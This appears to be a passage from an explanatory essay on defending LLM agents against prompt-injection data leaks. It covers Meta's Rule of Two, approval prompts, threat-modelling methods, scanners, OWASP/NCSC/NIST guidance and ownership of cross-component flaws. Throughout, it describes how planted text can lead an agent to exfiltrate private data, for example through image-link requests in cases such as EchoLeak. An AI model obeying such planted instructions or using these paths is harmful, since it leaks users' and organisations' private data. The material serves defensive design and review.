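The rule's categories are also coarse. One mailbox supplies both A and B, so removing either means filtering messages rather than switching off a tool. A note that an agent saves to its own memory may or may not count as a change of state. And although an agent with only A and C has no private data to leak, a hostile web page could still make it post spam or damage public records. Meta accepts part of this criticism. It says the rule does not cover every threat and supplements older principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. The coarseness is tolerable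 for data leaks because a designer can use the rule to find risky sessions and then examine their data paths.

A more practical objection is that useful agents often need all three properties. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that the agents businesses already use often combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Meta replies that the limit applies to a session, so one product can handle different tasks under different restrictions. This works for an employee who researches a hotel and later edits a budget, but not for the question about the contract renewal, which needs a stranger's email and a private memo together. To answer that question within the rule, the office assistant has to give up C.

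When an agent keeps all three, the rule relies heavily on human approval. Evoke Security (2025), which sells agent security, objects that this moves the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta itself warns that a user may blindly confirm a prompt, and that approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents working in the background. The defenders' best answer is to keep approvals rare and let ordinary code handle the other decisions. For example, Email-Bot's designers could let it email a fixed list of colleagues without approval and ask the user only about new recipients. ASD's ACSC similarly advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

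Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes permissions of this kind, which let users always allow, require approval for, or block each of Claude's actions. These permissions reduce the number of prompts, but a user could reasonably choose "always allow" for both searching mail and reading web pages without noticing that together they complete a path for leaking data. A better interface would warn about the combination when the user makes the second choice.

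### Diagrams and scanners

Security engineers reviewed whole systems long before LLM agents existed. In threat modelling, they commonly draw a data-flow diagram with boxes for programs and data stores, arrows for the data that moves between them, and lines for trust boundaries, where data passes between parties with different levels of trust. They then consider what could go wrong at each box and arrow, often using STRIDE, a checklist of threats such as tampering and information disclosure.

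This method suits agents reasonably well because the diagram covers both ends of the path, but people tend to draw only the flows they designed. A diagram of Copilot would certainly have had an arrow from the model to the answer window, but it might not have had one from the browser through the Teams preview service to any website. Listing sinks by effect can help find the missing arrows.

Several newer methods adapt threat modelling to agents. Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) introduced MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into layers. According to MAESTRO's *Overview*, the method covers threats that cross layers as well as those within one. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used security guidance, applies a catalogue of agent threats to systems with several agents in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025).

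MAESTRO's *Quickstart* offers a 30-minute version, with five minutes each for the business context, the layers, the trust boundaries and quick mitigations, and ten for the main threats. In that time a team can notice that a mailbox contains text written by strangers, but it probably can't find out what thirty approved hosts do with the requests they receive, so it would have to treat the result as a first draft.

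ASD's ACSC calls traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" for agents. It recommends STPA-Sec, a method that starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them. For the office assistant, the loss would be an outsider learning the contract price. One unsafe action would be the answer window requesting an image whose address depends on a private file. The analysis therefore starts with the end-to-end rule, which a diagram can omit and still be complete. ASD's ACSC also recommends a companion method, CAST, for investigating incidents.

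Software can do some of this review. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, a scanner that reads a program's code, identifies its data flows and classifies the threats. Its developers found it limited on agent code. A conventional scanner would flag a line that runs a system command but would not report that a model chooses the command after reading untrusted text. ChainFuzzer, the research tool that found hundreds of multi-tool vulnerabilities, addresses this limitation by running the agent as well as reading its code.

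A company can run a scanner after every change, whereas few human reviewers would have time to repeat their review that often. But a scanner can analyse only the software it has access to. No scan of Superhuman's code would have revealed that Google Forms stores an answer when a browser loads a link, unless someone had already added that fact to the scanner. Automated analysis can therefore keep a path review up to date more easily than it can replace the initial human review.

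### Guidance from OWASP, the NCSC and NIST

OWASP published the third version of its ranked list of risks for LLM applications on 4 August 2026, with prompt injection first again despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the other categories. EchoLeak would fall under at least three categories on the list: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling.

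TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises a separate list for agents, which starts with attacks that change an agent's goal, followed by the misuse of legitimate tools. Both lists help a team remember what to look for. But if a team assigned each category to a different person, it could work through either list without anyone following the contract price from the memo to the image host.

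A post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that compares injection with confused deputies comes closer to a design rule. In it, David C advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model. The post also passes on a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

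This principle is more precise than the Rule of Two because the restriction depends on who wrote the text. After the office assistant read the supplier's email, it could do only what the supplier may do, so it could no longer open the memo. But if it had read the memo first, the price would already be in the context, and removing its right to open files would be too late. The assistant would also have to lose access to every sink that the supplier can observe.

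David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early attempts may leave failed calls in the log. An image leak involves no tool call, so a company should also log image requests that the browser's policy blocks. The post concludes that a system that can't tolerate the risk remaining after these measures may not be a good use of an LLM. ASD's ACSC is stricter and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out the office assistant and most of the products in the cases above.

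NIST offers less on this problem so far, though more is coming. Its 8 January request for information on agent security (Federal Register, 2026) lists three groups of risks: attacks on the model through hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that still behave harmfully. All three concern the model, so an overly broad list of approved hosts fits none of them, even though it may determine whether an injection leads to a leak.

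Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that respondents to NIST's request for information broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the top threat, and that they considered defences inside the model insufficient. They preferred adding to NIST's existing frameworks over creating a new one for agents.

NIST is preparing such additions, called overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated in October 2026, proposes one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. The only overlay document it offers for download is an outline for predictive AI. (The title follows a September executive order that tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

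In November, NIST also published a draft catalogue of attacks and mitigations in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). The draft is open for comment until 18 December and, according to a bulletin (NIST, 2026), focuses on attacks on agent systems. A shared vocabulary would help people report these flaws, but companies designing agents now can't wait for the overlays.

### What component review does better

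People reviewing a data path have to trust much of what they are told about its components. If the reviewers of Copilot had written "the filter removes outside links", their diagram would have shown the path as closed. Only someone who tested the filter itself, with every notation that Markdown allows, would have found the form it missed. The sanitizer in SearchLeak that ran too late and Claude Code's careless comparison of host names would also have been found only by testing those components. The people who maintain a component are the most likely to find such faults.

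Component review also catches ordinary bugs, such as a log viewer without a sign-in page. It is easier than path review to divide among teams and repeat automatically, and it gives clear results, because a component either meets its specification or doesn't. Path review requires more judgment, for example about whether an image host's customers count as outsiders.

The two reviews work best when each informs the other. The path review identifies the few components whose failure would open a path, so their teams can test them much more thoroughly than the rest. In return, each team should report what its component does beyond its main purpose, including which outside addresses it contacts and who can see the requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives another example of a fact that one component can't establish. A valid credential may give an agent access to a system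 without showing which actions someone has authorised, so security teams also have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

### Who owns a flaw between components

A path review may find leaks that no team considers its own. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to define in their policies who owns the risks from agents, but does not say who should own a flaw in how two teams' or two suppliers' components combine.

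Whoever connected the components is the strongest candidate to review the whole data path. For the office assistant, that is the team that assembled it, even though the team doesn't run the image host. The host's owner can't know that the approved list one customer uses for newsletter pictures now also applies to a model that reads private files, but the team can. The team can also break the path without changing a service that thousands of other companies use.

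This puts a heavy burden on the team that assembles the system. ASD's ACSC says a system should include only components that its owner fully understands, including any outside processes they may trigger. Few customers could meet that standard for a large cloud service, so suppliers would have to help by documenting side effects as carefully as features. The guidance also recommends a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, but that list alone wouldn't show that one component sends another's data to an outside address.

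Companies' handling of bug reports suggests that ownership is a real problem. Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, partly because it had to find the right teams. Screening services closed the reports on Notion AI and OpenAI's log page as not applicable, and Anthropic at first closed the report on Claude's file uploads as out of scope. These cases can't show how often initial screening goes wrong, because researchers have more reason to write about rejected reports.

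One likely cause is that triage staff usually start by asking which product is defective. Someone reporting a pure composition vulnerability can't name one, and each team that receives the report can truthfully reply that its component works as intended. Triage staff also have good reason to be strict about prompt injection reports, because it is easy to make a model follow a planted instruction and many such demonstrations are harmless.

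A better report form would require the source of the planted text, the private data it reached, and who could read that data at the end. It would still exclude a report in which the model merely says something silly, but would accept one in which a stranger received a customer's passport details, even if every component met its specification. The report would then go to the owner of the whole path, who would close it only after repeating the demonstration and checking for other routes to the same sink. If Microsoft had recomputed Copilot's paths after EchoLeak, it might have noticed that Bing could relay data as Teams could.

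Responsibility for the whole path is hardest to assign when users connect tools from different suppliers themselves, since they usually can't review the result. The maker of the agent application is better placed to do so because every path passes through its controller or its display, and it could warn users when a new connection completes a path. Meta suggests that tools declare which Rule of Two properties they have, which would let the application check new connections automatically. But a supplier might honestly but mistakenly declare that a tool that only reads web pages can't communicate externally, so the application's maker would have to test such declarations before relying on them.
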